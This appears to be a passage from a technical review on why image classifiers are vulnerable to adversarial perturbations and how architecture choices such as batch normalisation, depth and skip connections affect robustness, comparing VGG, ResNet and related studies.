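The attacker subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature. These features now have exactly the distribution they would have under the opposite label, and the first feature stays as it was. Going against the weak features has become the only way to be right. The two kinds of input have also swapped frequencies, because a first feature that is correct now conflicts with the rest. Robust accuracy is therefore at most

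(1 − p)a + pb.

The b term is p/(1 − p) times as large as in the clean error, and the a term is no larger, because p is at least one half. The whole expression is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times δ.

The theorem applies to every classifier, regardless of its architecture or the amount of training data. Su and colleagues cited it as a technical explanation of the downward trend across their 18 networks, but it supports that explanation only loosely. The formula limits robust accuracy to less than clean accuracy only when clean accuracy exceeds p. Nobody knows what p would be for ImageNet, or whether ImageNet resembles the theorem's task. The formula also sets only an upper limit on robust accuracy, so an inaccurate network can be fragile too, as MobileNet-0.50-160 was.

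Some evidence suggests that real images contain both kinds of feature. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Standard training put weight even on pixels that were barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored every pixel below a certain correlation. When they used standard training on only the most correlated pixels and then added less correlated ones, accuracy rose and robustness fell.

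### Robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) extended this idea to deep networks and photographs. It defines a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For labels y of ±1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker perturbs each image, within the budget, to make y·f(x) as small as possible. A non-robust feature is useful on clean images but fails this second test.

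The task above has both kinds of feature. Each weak feature has an average agreement of 0.03 with the label, which the attacker changes to −0.03. The first feature's agreement is 0.9, and the same attack lowers it only to 0.84. Standard training does not account for this difference, because any feature that predicts the label reduces the loss.

To test whether non-robust features matter in practice, Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove them from CIFAR-10. They took an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and, for each training image, adjusted an unrelated image until the network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the original. They gave the new image the original's label. In principle, the only features in the new image that predict this label are those the robust network uses, because whatever remains of the starting image is unrelated to the label. As a control, they repeated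 the procedure with a standard ResNet-50. They then trained new networks on each set in the standard way and tested them on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with ℓ2-bounded attacks.

| Training images | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt with the robust network | Standard | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
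| Rebuilt with the standard network | Standard | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the first rebuilt set produced a fairly robust network that had never trained on an adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues tested its robustness with up to 2,500 PGD steps and found that adding more steps stopped making a difference. An adversarially trained network had shaped the images, so the robustness came indirectly from adversarial training, but it reached the new network only through the data. They got the same results when the new network's architecture differed from that of the network used to rebuild the images.

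Their second experiment kept only the non-robust features. They attacked each training image, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until a standard network classified it as a different class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, every image in the new set is mislabelled. They chose the new class at random in one version and always used the next class in the list in the other, so dogs were labelled "frog".

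Networks trained on these sets classified ordinary CIFAR-10 test images with 63.3% accuracy for the random version and 43.7% for the fixed one (guessing would give 10%). On Restricted ImageNet, which merges some ImageNet classes into nine broad groups such as dogs and birds, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%. The fixed version is more convincing evidence despite its lower scores. A network that learned what a person sees in those pictures would mislabel every test image, calling dogs frogs, for example, and score zero, so the 43.7% must come from the perturbations. In the random version, a little robust information may leak in, because the attack can also shift robust features slightly towards the new label. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it accounts for a small amount of accuracy.

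These experiments show that non-robust features exist and that networks can learn from them, but not that every adversarial example relies on such features. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and treats them as blind spots specific to one set of weights. The distinction matters for architecture because features come from the data, which all networks share, while a bug may not recur even when the same architecture is retrained.

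### Classes that lie far apart

If images of different classes were nearly identical, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels in four image sets, including SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They compared training images with each other and test images with training images. An attacker can move each image by up to ε, so two images must be more than 2ε apart for their permitted regions not to overlap.

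| Image set | Budget ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Training distance divided by 2ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 3.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 1.5 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 18 |

The figures leave out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images. Two of the budgets are fairly small, but the conclusion also holds for larger ones, because the classes would still be far enough apart at 0.3 for MNIST and 4/255 for Restricted ImageNet.

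Yang and colleagues use this separation to derive a classifier that is both accurate and robust. It gives an image the label of the class with the nearest member. Suppose every two classes are at least 2r apart and an attacker moves an image by less than r. The altered image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so its label stays the same. The classifier's scores are distances, which cannot change faster than the image does. This limits the slope everywhere near the image, not only at the image, so the ratio in the margin-and-gradient estimate gives a guaranteed distance.

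Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They point out that in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, points from opposite classes can lie arbitrarily close together, because normal distributions are unbounded. The classes are therefore not separated, and the bound for that task does not contradict Yang and colleagues' theorem.

But these measurements are weaker support than they seem, because the theorem needs separation between all possible images and the table covers only those in the data sets. Data from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. With 10,000 noisy features, two points from opposite classes almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, and the test requires only 0.12. Yet no classifier for that task is both 99% accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply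 perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution, but they argue that close pairs from opposite classes must be rare if none appear in the test sets.

Human vision is better evidence that an accurate and robust classifier exists for photographs. As *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues, people label these data sets, and small perturbations do not affect their judgement. But Tsipras and colleagues argue that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly by using brittle features that people ignore. If so, gaining the last few points of accuracy may still reduce robustness.

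### A classifier can exist and still be out of reach

Even if such a classifier exists, training may not find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* proves this for a family of artificial tasks. In each task, the label is a function of several robust features, and this function differs from task to task. A small non-robust feature also reveals the label. Every task has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and a simple learning method always finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy. But the training data contain too little information to learn the function of the robust features. Averaged over the family, no learning method reaches 51% robust accuracy, which is barely better than guessing.

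So a robust and accurate classifier could exist even though accurate networks are fragile in practice. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simpler case with many perfectly accurate classifiers, where standard training produces a fragile one and adversarial training produces one that is also perfectly robust.

Yang and colleagues' training results suggest that photographs are closer to the harder case. Under a ten-step PGD attack, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified about 93% of the training images but only 44% of the test images, so most of the loss came from failing to generalise to new images. On SVHN, they added dropout, which switches off random units during training, to a variant of adversarial training called TRADES. Clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%, so the original network had not reached an unavoidable limit.

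Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *Robust Alignment* that adversarial training still reduces clean accuracy, which researchers commonly attribute to the more complicated decision boundaries it produces. They found that weakening the attack on training images near a boundary could improve clean accuracy with little effect on robustness. This loss of accuracy therefore seems to come at least partly from the training method.

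### Does vulnerability grow with image size?

The theories above attribute the problem to the data or to training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues looked instead at networks' initial weights. Goodfellow and colleagues had argued that an ℓ∞ attack gains strength in proportion to the number of inputs n, but this assumes that the weights stay the same size as n grows. In practice, programmers set a unit's initial weights to a typical size of 1/√n, to keep its output from growing with n. Changing all n inputs by ε then moves the output by about εn/√n, or ε√n.

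Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same √n growth in vulnerability holds at the start of training for a wide class of deep networks, and that how the layers are arranged makes almost no difference. The proof does not cover ResNets, because skip connections break its assumption about the weights, though they expect the principle to carry over. To test whether the growth persists after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained similar networks at each size. Clean accuracy did not change, but vulnerability grew roughly with √n. Adversarial training weakened the effect and, when strong enough, removed it.

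Copying pixels adds no information, so a larger input need not make a network more vulnerable. A linear classifier could divide each pixel's weight evenly among its copies and keep exactly the same ℓ∞ robustness. It is still unclear why training does not lead to something similar.

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, blame the training setup. They point out that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used batch normalisation. They repeated the test on enlarged MNIST digits with a small fully connected network, trained with and without batch normalisation, and with and without weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The table gives accuracy under a 100-step ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.1.

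| Image width | Neither | Batch normalisation only | Weight decay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 66.7% | 22.9% | – | – |
| 56 | 53.2% | 8.6% | 87.9% | 66.2% |
| 84 | 47.6% | 6.1% | 87.9% | 65.1% |

Removing batch normalisation raises robustness at every image size, but without weight decay, robustness still falls as the images grow. Weight decay nearly eliminates this fall with or without batch normalisation, although the network with both weight decay and batch normalisation loses clean accuracy, dropping to 93.3% at width 84.

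Since rescaling a linear classifier does not move its boundary, weight decay must work by changing what the classifier learns. When the weights are large, images on the correct side soon have scores so high that they stop contributing to the loss, and the few images near or beyond the boundary determine its position. When the weights are small, all the images continue to contribute, and training places the boundary far from most of them.

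Galloway and colleagues conclude that image size and vulnerability have no inherent relationship. Their evidence is good for enlarged digits, although they had to choose a stronger penalty for larger images. They did not test photographs with real extra detail, for which Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found much the same dependence on size.

### What the theories predict about architecture

These theories differ on what kind of architectural change should affect robustness, but none predicts that VGG is more robust than ResNet.

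On the margin-and-gradient account, a layer or connection makes a network easier to fool if it steepens the gradient without raising the margin in proportion. This can happen even when clean accuracy stays the same or improves. The gradients should therefore show whether adding or removing a part will raise or lower robustness, unless that part also changes how sharply the scores curve.

Tsipras and colleagues' bound is the same for every architecture. If classifying photographs resembles their task, no design should combine very high clean accuracy with high robust accuracy. Adversarial training should then lower every network's clean accuracy towards what the robust features alone can support. Yang and colleagues' argument, by contrast, implies that an architecture that generalises better should be able to improve both clean and robust accuracy.

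If Ilyas and colleagues are right, architecture affects robustness through the features a network learns. Two architectures that learn similar non-robust features should misclassify the same adversarial images, and adversarial examples should transfer less often between architectures that learn different ones. Adversarial examples that exploit bugs specific to one set of weights should hardly ever transfer between networks.

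Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' theorems imply that image size should affect robustness and the arrangement of layers should not. All else equal, the ℓ∞ changes needed to fool a network that takes 299-pixel images should be about 25% smaller than for one that takes 224-pixel images. A large gap in robustness between two plain designs with the same input size would have to come from training. Galloway and colleagues' results suggest checking batch normalisation and weight decay first. The original ResNet uses batch normalisation and the original VGG does not.

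## Experiments that change one part of the network

The most direct way to find out what one part of a network does is to train the network with and without it. VGG suits this test for batch normalisation because it predates the technique and, up to a moderate depth, trains with or without it. Galloway and colleagues chose VGG for this reason. Researchers developed ResNet with batch normalisation, so removing it also disrupts other design choices they made with it in place.

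### Batch normalisation in matched networks

Galloway and colleagues trained VGG8, an eight-layer VGG, on the SVHN house numbers and on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 they also trained a WideResNet, a 28-layer ResNet with ten times the usual number of filters. Deep ResNets are hard to train without any normalisation, so for the comparison they kept one batch normalisation layer and used Fixup, a way of setting the initial weights that makes most of the normalisation layers unnecessary. They repeated each run from three or five random starts and attacked the trained networks with 20 steps of PGD in ℓ∞. The attack could change each pixel value by up to about two 8-bit brightness steps on CIFAR-10 and four on SVHN.

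| Network | Images | Batch normalisation | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8 | SVHN | No | 92.6% | 27.1% |
| VGG8 | SVHN | Yes | 94.5% | 10% |
| VGG8 | CIFAR-10 | No | 87.9% | 52.9% |
| VGG8 | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | One layer | 94.6% | 20.3% |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | Yes | 95.9% | 14.9% |

Batch normalisation raised clean accuracy by one or two points in each pair and lowered robust accuracy by 5 to 17 points. The standard errors were about a point or less, so chance differences between runs do not explain the drop in robust accuracy. A weak attack does not explain it either, because doubling the number of PGD steps on a VGG16 lowered its accuracy by only 0.4 points. Batch normalisation also lowered accuracy under random noise, which involves no attack that could fail (79% without it and 73% with it for VGG8 on CIFAR-10).

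The table also allows a rough estimate of how much of the gap between the two designs the layer can explain. VGG8 without the layer scores 38 points higher than the WideResNet with it. Adding the layer to VGG8 narrows this gap by 17 points, while removing most of it from the WideResNet narrows the gap by only 5. More than half of the gap must have another cause, and the two networks also differ by 20 layers in depth, greatly in width, and in their use of skip connections.

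The ℓ2 results for VGG8 on CIFAR-10 are less reliable. Galloway and colleagues set the ℓ2 budget large enough to permit every change that the ℓ∞ budget permits, so the ℓ2 attack should do at least as much damage. Yet VGG8 without batch normalisation scored 65.6% under the ℓ2 attack and 52.9% under the ℓ∞ attack. Unless its settings differed from the published ones, the ℓ2 attack must have missed many perturbations that would have fooled the network. VGG8's 56-point lead over the WideResNet under this attack is not a reliable measure of their difference in robustness.

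For ImageNet they used pretrained networks from torchvision, a software library that offers each VGG with and without the layer. The attack budget was small, about 0.6 of a brightness step. They counted a prediction as correct if the true label was among the network's five highest-scoring labels.

| Network | Robust top-5 accuracy without batch normalisation | With it |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 37.1% | 26.1% |
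| VGG-13 | 29.2% | 20.6% |
| VGG-16 | 32.8% | 22.0% |
| VGG-19 | 34.2% | 24.5% |

The loss is between 8.5 and 11 points in each pair. Counting only the top guess, it is 2.4 to 4.2 points, from a lower starting level. The library does not publish its training settings, so the two models in a pair may differ in other ways, but the result is consistent across all four pairs. ResNet-18, which has batch normalisation, scored 31.1% in the same test, higher than all four VGGs with batch normalisation but only one of the four without it.

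### VGG against ResNet with the layer held constant

In *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) trained ResNets without batch normalisation on ImageNet to make the comparison that the older studies lacked. They took their VGGs from torchvision. The robust accuracies below are against a 20-step PGD attack.

| Network | Batch normalisation | Clean accuracy | ℓ∞, ε = 1/255 | ℓ2, ε = 0.25 |
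|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | No | 71.6% | 1.79% | 15.6% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 73.4% | 0.55% | 6.0% |
| ResNet-18 | No | 66.5% | 1.24% | 30.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 70.5% | 0.14% | 16.8% |
| ResNet-50 | No | 71.6% | 2.17% | 28.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Yes | 76.5% | 0.53% | 19.5% |

The usual comparison is between VGG16 without batch normalisation and ResNet-50 with it. In ℓ∞, VGG16 then has a robust accuracy of 1.79%, against 0.53% for ResNet-50. When both networks have batch normalisation they are level, and when both lack it ResNet-50 is slightly ahead. On this evidence, VGG16 led the usual ResNet-50 because it lacked batch normalisation, not because of the rest of its design.

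But all the ℓ∞ figures are close to zero, and the difference between 0.55% and 0.53% is two images in ten thousand. VGG16 also scores higher than ResNet-18 in both conditions. When Benz and colleagues repeated the attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss instead of cross-entropy, VGG16 without the layer fell from 1.79% to 0.23%, compared with 0.19% for ResNet-50 with the layer. So most of the threefold lead may have come from the choice of loss.

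The ℓ2 budget is more informative because it is much smaller, about a sixth of the ℓ2 length of a change of 1/255 to every value. Without batch normalisation, VGG16 and ResNet-50 have the same clean accuracy, 71.6%, but ResNet-50 has nearly twice the robust accuracy, so neither clean accuracy nor batch normalisation can explain the difference. Even with batch normalisation, ResNet-50 has higher robust accuracy under this budget than VGG16 without it.

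This reverses the older ℓ2 comparisons, where fooling VGG took changes about 1.6 times as large as fooling ResNet. The size of the budget may explain the difference. If Brendel and colleagues scaled their pixel values from 0 to 1, their DeepFool medians correspond to ℓ2 distances of about 0.17 for VGG-19 and 0.10 for ResNet-50. A budget of 0.25 exceeds both medians, so it tests only the minority of images that are hardest to attack. ResNet-50 could be weaker on a typical image but have more of these very resistant images, so the two robust-accuracy curves would cross. The other possible explanation is that the studies used different weights.

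On CIFAR-10, VGG keeps its lead. Under ℓ∞ attack at 1/255, Benz and colleagues measured accuracies of 63.2% for VGG16 and 49.3% for ResNet-50 without batch normalisation, and 56.1% and 36.4% with it. However, they trained the ResNet with a learning rate ten times higher and on a different schedule. Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, also found VGG16 ahead, by 53.7% to 29.1%, when both networks used batch normalisation. Their stated budget of 0.02 is five times larger, and a standard VGG16 should not score almost as well there as at 1/255, so either the attack was weak or the units differ. Still, all three studies found VGG more robust than ResNet on CIFAR-10.

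A weak attack can even reverse the apparent effect of batch normalisation, making it seem to protect a network. Under single-step FGSM on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 4/255, VGG16 scored 51.3% with batch normalisation and 23.3% without it.

### How batch normalisation might reduce robustness

Once a network is trained, batch normalisation uses fixed constants, so any harm it does to robustness must come from the size of those constants or from its effect on the other weights during training.

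Galloway and colleagues think batch normalisation destroys information about distance. During training it gives every unit the same mean and variance, whatever the batch contains, so later layers cannot use these quantities to distinguish a clear example of a class from a borderline one. To illustrate this, they passed points on two concentric circles through an untrained network of linear layers. The circles had mixed by the 14th layer with batch normalisation, but stayed separate at any depth without it. An untrained linear network differs considerably from a working classifier, however, and when they trained small networks on the same circles, accuracy under random noise was only slightly lower with batch normalisation (94.8%) than without it (96.1%).

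A recent proof shows how bad the distortion can get. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, consider a network of m linear layers, each followed by batch normalisation, with weight matrices that preserve every distance. The weights cannot amplify anything. Even so, it is possible to choose them so that the ratio of output change to input change, for some pair of inputs, is at least

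C · e^(γm),

where C and γ are positive constants for a given width. The idea is that dividing by a small standard deviation means multiplying by a large number. If the inputs in a batch hardly vary in some direction, normalisation can stretch that direction a little at every layer until a minute difference has become as large as any other. A second batch with no variation at all in that direction has nothing to stretch, so two batches that started almost identical end far apart.

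This is a worst case, and for randomly chosen pairs of nearby inputs, Soleymani and colleagues found that the ratio hardly grew with depth. The theorem also treats a whole batch as the input and computes means and variances from that batch, as happens in training, whereas a finished network uses fixed ones. They tested one prediction on a pretrained ResNet-56 with CIFAR-10 images. Any image can be broken down into a sum of simple row-and-column patterns, and noise that only changed the strength of an image's existing patterns did much less harm than pixel noise of equal energy. This fits the theory, but the test compared kinds of noise on one network with batch normalisation, so it cannot show that batch normalisation is responsible.

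Awais and colleagues suspect that the fixed means and variances contribute to the vulnerability. These statistics come from clean training images, and an attack shifts the activations away from them. When the researchers recomputed them from each batch of attacked images, ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 rose from 29.1% to 55.1%, while VGG16's rose only from 53.7% to 57.6%. Clean accuracy fell by two to five points. Because recomputing the statistics changes the network, the gain is real only if the attack targeted the changed network. Perturbations made for the fixed-statistics version would be less effective against another one.

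Other kinds of normalisation provide a test of these ideas. Layer, instance and group normalisation each compute the mean and variance from a single image, without stored statistics. Layer normalisation uses all the units in a layer, instance normalisation uses one filter's responses, and group normalisation uses the responses of a group of filters. Benz and colleagues trained networks with each method and measured their robust accuracy under ℓ2 perturbations with a budget of 0.25.

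| Network | Images | None | Batch | Instance | Layer | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | CIFAR-10 | 34.0% | 28.6% | 13.4% | 28.9% | 26.7% |
| ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 29.2% | 9.2% | 10.8% | 7.2% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 30.4% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 19.7% | 19.8% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 28.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% | 17.4% | 20.3% |

Every kind of normalisation lowers robust accuracy in every row of the table, so neither out-of-date statistics nor the mixing of images within a batch can fully explain the loss. A trade-off with clean accuracy does not fully explain it either. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 with layer normalisation was slightly less accurate on clean images than ResNet-50 without normalisation (71.1% against 71.6%), and much less robust.

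Benz and colleagues' own explanation is that batch normalisation makes a network rely more on non-robust features. They trained a ResNet-18 on one of Ilyas and colleagues' relabelled image sets, where only the non-robust features predict the label. The network began to learn after about 25 passes through the data with batch normalisation, but never did better than guessing without it. They then built a set in which each image's robust features indicated one class and its non-robust features another. With batch normalisation, the network followed the robust features at first, up to about 80% of the time, and later switched to the non-robust ones. Without it, the network followed the robust features throughout.

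These results are striking, but batch normalisation makes training easier in general, and faint patterns may be the hardest thing to learn without it. Networks without the layer must also learn many non-robust features from ordinary photographs, because VGG16, which lacks it, loses nearly all its accuracy at a budget of 1/255.

Benz and colleagues compare networks with different clean accuracies using a measure they call local input gradient similarity (LIGS). It is the average cosine similarity between the gradient of the loss at an image and the gradient at the same image with a little random noise added. A value of 1 means the gradient keeps its direction, and 0 means the two directions are unrelated. Batch normalisation lowered LIGS throughout standard training. When the researchers added a term to the training loss that rewarded high LIGS, robust accuracy rose considerably and clean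 accuracy changed little.

LIGS explains the FGSM result well, because a single large step is unreliable where the gradient changes direction within a short distance. It is less convincing as a measure of robustness. A linear classifier's gradient points along the same line everywhere, so its LIGS is 1 no matter how close its decision boundary is to the images.

### Depth and width

VGG16 and ResNet-50 also differ in depth, and the studies disagree on whether depth increases or reduces robustness. In Galloway and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the robust accuracy of VGGs without batch normalisation fell from 55.6% at 8 layers to 53.7% at 11 and 40.3% at 13, while clean accuracy rose by about two points. They could not train VGGs deeper than 13 layers without batch normalisation. With batch normalisation, robust accuracy was 40.6% at 8 layers and around 29% at 13, 16 and 19. On SVHN, the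 deeper VGGs with batch normalisation were more robust than VGG8, scoring between 19% and 24% compared with 10%. For fully connected networks on MNIST, Galloway and colleagues report in the main text that robustness without batch normalisation increased with depth, but in the appendix they report little or no relationship.

Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, varied depth and width separately. The networks were plain stacks of convolutions with batch normalisation, trained on photographs of 101 kinds of food. Kent attacked each network by searching for the small perturbation that changed its output most, then divided the size of the output change by the size of the input change. The average of this figure is the susceptibility ratio, and a higher ratio means a more sensitive network.

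| Layers | 32 filters per layer | 256 filters per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 579 | 577 |
| 4 | 1,470 | 1,696 |
| 8 | 2,144 | 2,371 |
| 16 | 2,361 | 2,846 |
| 32 | 3,163 | 3,257 |
| 64 | 2,046 | 2,472 |

Making the networks eight times wider changed little. Adding layers raised the ratio more than fivefold up to 32 layers, after which it fell, which Kent does not explain. Depth had much less effect in ResNets. The ratio was 781 for ResNet-18 and 847 for ResNet-152, which has more than eight times as many layers.

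The susceptibility ratio corresponds to the gradient in the margin-and-gradient estimate but leaves out the margin. It therefore rises when a network's scores are scaled up, even though scaling them doesn't move the decision boundary. Kent partly answers this objection by also measuring accuracy under attack, which fell steadily as the ratio rose (a correlation of −0.91 at one attack size). But the attack took only five steps, and the comparison used only images that every network classified correctly.

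Kent acknowledges that the result contradicts earlier work in which deeper networks were more robust than wider ones, but notes that those studies used elaborate modern designs whose other features could have affected the outcome. Skip connections may be one such feature. Greater depth reduced robustness in Kent's plain networks and in the plain VGGs on CIFAR-10, but it made little difference to Kent's ResNets and was associated with slightly larger ℓ∞ distances within the ResNet family tested by Su and colleagues. The SVHN result does not fit this pattern. In Benz and colleagues' tests, greater depth slightly lowered LIGS and greater width slightly raised it.

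### Skip connections

Skip connections may limit how much a perturbation grows with depth, but the amount of growth depends entirely on what training does to the blocks. If each layer of a plain network makes a perturbation 20% larger, the perturbation is about 9,000 times its original size after 50 layers. If the part that each residual block adds to its input enlarges the perturbation by only 2%, it is 2.7 times its original size after 50 blocks. However, a plain layer can also shrink a perturbation, while a skip connection passes on whatever comes in.

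Cazenavette, Murdock and Lucey (2020), in *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, offer a more formal argument that depth and skip connections both help. They treat a layer as an attempt to describe its input as a combination of a few patterns from a fixed collection. If two patterns are nearly the same, a tiny change in the input can move a lot of weight from one to the other. For two patterns of length 1 whose inner product is μ, the weights can change by up to

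1 / √(1 − μ)

times as much as the input does, which is ten times when μ is 0.99. The largest such inner product in the collection is its mutual coherence. Treating all the layers of a network as one large collection, Cazenavette and colleagues argue that more layers and more connections between them reduce the lowest coherence the network can have. Training need not reach that minimum, so the argument shows only what is possible. Their experiments do not test an ordinary ResNet either. They replaced the usual single pass through the network with a procedure that repeatedly adjusts all the layers together, and it was this procedure that improved robustness on CIFAR-10.

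Cheng and Hu (2020), in *Architectural Resilience to Foreground-and-Background Adversarial Noise*, reached the opposite conclusion about skip connections. They trained several networks on MNIST to about 99% accuracy and then altered randomly chosen pixels, which tests resistance to noise rather than to adversarial examples. After 200 changes from white to black, VGG-19 still classified 74.8% of the digits correctly and ResNet-50 44.7%. With changes along the edges of the digits, the figures were 73.2% and 39.7%. Deeper ResNets did better than shallow ones. ResNet-50 also uses batch normalisation, which the standard VGG-19 lacks and which Galloway and colleagues had already found to reduce accuracy under noise. The gap between the two networks may therefore have nothing to do with skip connections.

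In the cleanest test, which was small, Benz and colleagues removed only the skip connections from ResNets. This barely affected LIGS in a 20-layer network. In a 56-layer network it made a clear difference early in training, but little of the difference remained at the end. If LIGS is a fair guide, skip connections affect robustness much less than normalisation does, though a comparison of robust accuracy would be better evidence. Galloway and colleagues found that their WideResNets scored below their VGGs with or without batch normalisation, and recommended that later work isolate the effect of skip connections.

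### Style transfer and the early layers

Style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture, provides a different kind of evidence about VGG. A program adjusts an image's pixels until its activations in a trained classifier resemble the photograph's in some layers (the content) and the other picture's in others (the style). VGG works well for this, while most other designs don't, at least without extra techniques.

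Nakano (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Neural Style Transfer*, a comment in the online journal Distill, proposed a reason why VGG works better than ResNet for style transfer. Ilyas and colleagues had found that VGG was much worse than other designs at learning a ResNet-50's non-robust features. If VGG responds less to patterns that people cannot see, matching its activations should produce pictures that look right to people. Nakano tested this by replacing the weights of an ordinary ResNet-50 with those of an adversarially trained one and changing nothing else. The pictures improved greatly, to about the level of VGG-19, though with somewhat more visual noise. Nakano chose the best picture for each network by eye.

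The explanation had two weaknesses, as Nakano and Ilyas and colleagues both recognised. VGG's predictions are only slightly more robust than ResNet's, and that difference seems too small to have such a large effect. And AlexNet is more robust than VGG but had a reputation for failing at style transfer. In their published reply, Ilyas and colleagues reported that AlexNet does work if the program uses its early layers. They also found that the choice of network matters for style but hardly matters for content, since an ordinary ResNet-50 handled content perfectly well. Because style transfer takes the style from early layers, they measured the robustness of single layers instead of whole networks.

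For a layer that turns an image x into a list of activations f(x), they defined

R(f) = average of max ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂ / average of ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖₂.

The numerator is the furthest an attacker can move the layer's output by replacing x with an image x′ within a small distance of it. The denominator is the typical distance between the outputs for two unrelated images. If an attack can move the output by 2 and the outputs for unrelated images are typically 10 apart, R(f) is 0.2. A lower value means the layer is more robust. Multiplying all the activations by a constant doesn't change the ratio, which avoids the problem with Kent's measure.

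By this measure, the first few layers of VGG16 and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet-50, although neither network was adversarially trained. Ilyas and colleagues then tried style transfer with one layer at a time. Every layer of the robust ResNet gave some result, including the last. With VGG and AlexNet, style transfer worked using the early layers but failed using the later ones, which were not robust. So VGG seems to differ from an ordinary ResNet mostly near the input, and most of its advantage is gone by the time the network makes a prediction.

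Batch normalisation complicates this finding as well. The standard ResNet-50 uses it but the standard VGG16 and AlexNet don't, so any network without batch normalisation might have robust early layers. Measuring R(f) for a VGG16 with batch normalisation would be a simple check. The attack used to search for the maximum in the numerator may also miss it, so the true values of R(f) may be higher.

Later work supports the emphasis on early layers. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) divided ResNets and batch-normalised VGGs into six blocks each, reset some of the blocks and retrained only those. On CIFAR-10, adversarially retraining only the early blocks made an ordinary network robust, but adversarially retraining only the later blocks did not. Standard retraining of just the first two blocks removed the robustness of an adversarially trained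 network. Both results held for VGGs and ResNets. On ImageNet, where Siddiqui and Breuel tested only ResNet-50, the middle blocks mattered as well.

Early layers can be this important even though VGG has robust early layers and fragile predictions. In Siddiqui and Breuel's experiment, the early blocks learned, under attack, to produce activations that the later blocks would classify correctly. VGG's early layers, which had no such training, limit how far a perturbation moves the activations, but the later layers can still amplify the movement that remains.

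The pattern extends beyond convolutional networks to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) describes a method for cancelling an attack's effects inside the network. Cancelling them in the first layer alone restored most of the accuracy, while cancelling them only in the last layers left it near zero.

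## Thousands of architectures trained the same way

Adding or removing one layer isolates its effect, but only in the few networks that researchers try. Published weights cover more designs, but those networks were also trained differently. Neural architecture search, which uses programs to look for good network designs, has produced data that avoid both problems. Researchers train every network in a large family with one recipe and publish the results, so that others can test search methods with little computation. Two groups have measured the robustness of all the networks in one such family, NAS-Bench-201. Clean accuracy predicted robust accuracy almost perfectly after adversarial training, but poorly after standard training.

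### A cell with six connections

Every network in NAS-Bench-201 (Dong and Yang, 2020) repeats one small block, called a cell, within a fixed outer layout. A cell has four nodes, each holding the activations at one point in the computation. Each node receives input from every earlier node, giving six connections in total. Each connection carries one of five operations: a 3×3 convolution, a 1×1 convolution, 3×3 average pooling (which replaces each value with the mean of its neighbourhood), a skip connection, or nothing. This allows 5⁶ = 15,625 cells, but some are equivalent, leaving 6,466 distinct ones.

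Three convolutions in a row, with nothing on the other connections, make a plain stack like VGG's. Adding a skip connection from the first node to the last makes it something like a ResNet block. Dong and Yang trained the networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, which contains images from 120 ImageNet classes shrunk to 16×16 pixels. Every convolution in a cell has batch normalisation, so the collection can't be used to study what happens without it.

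### Robustness after standard training

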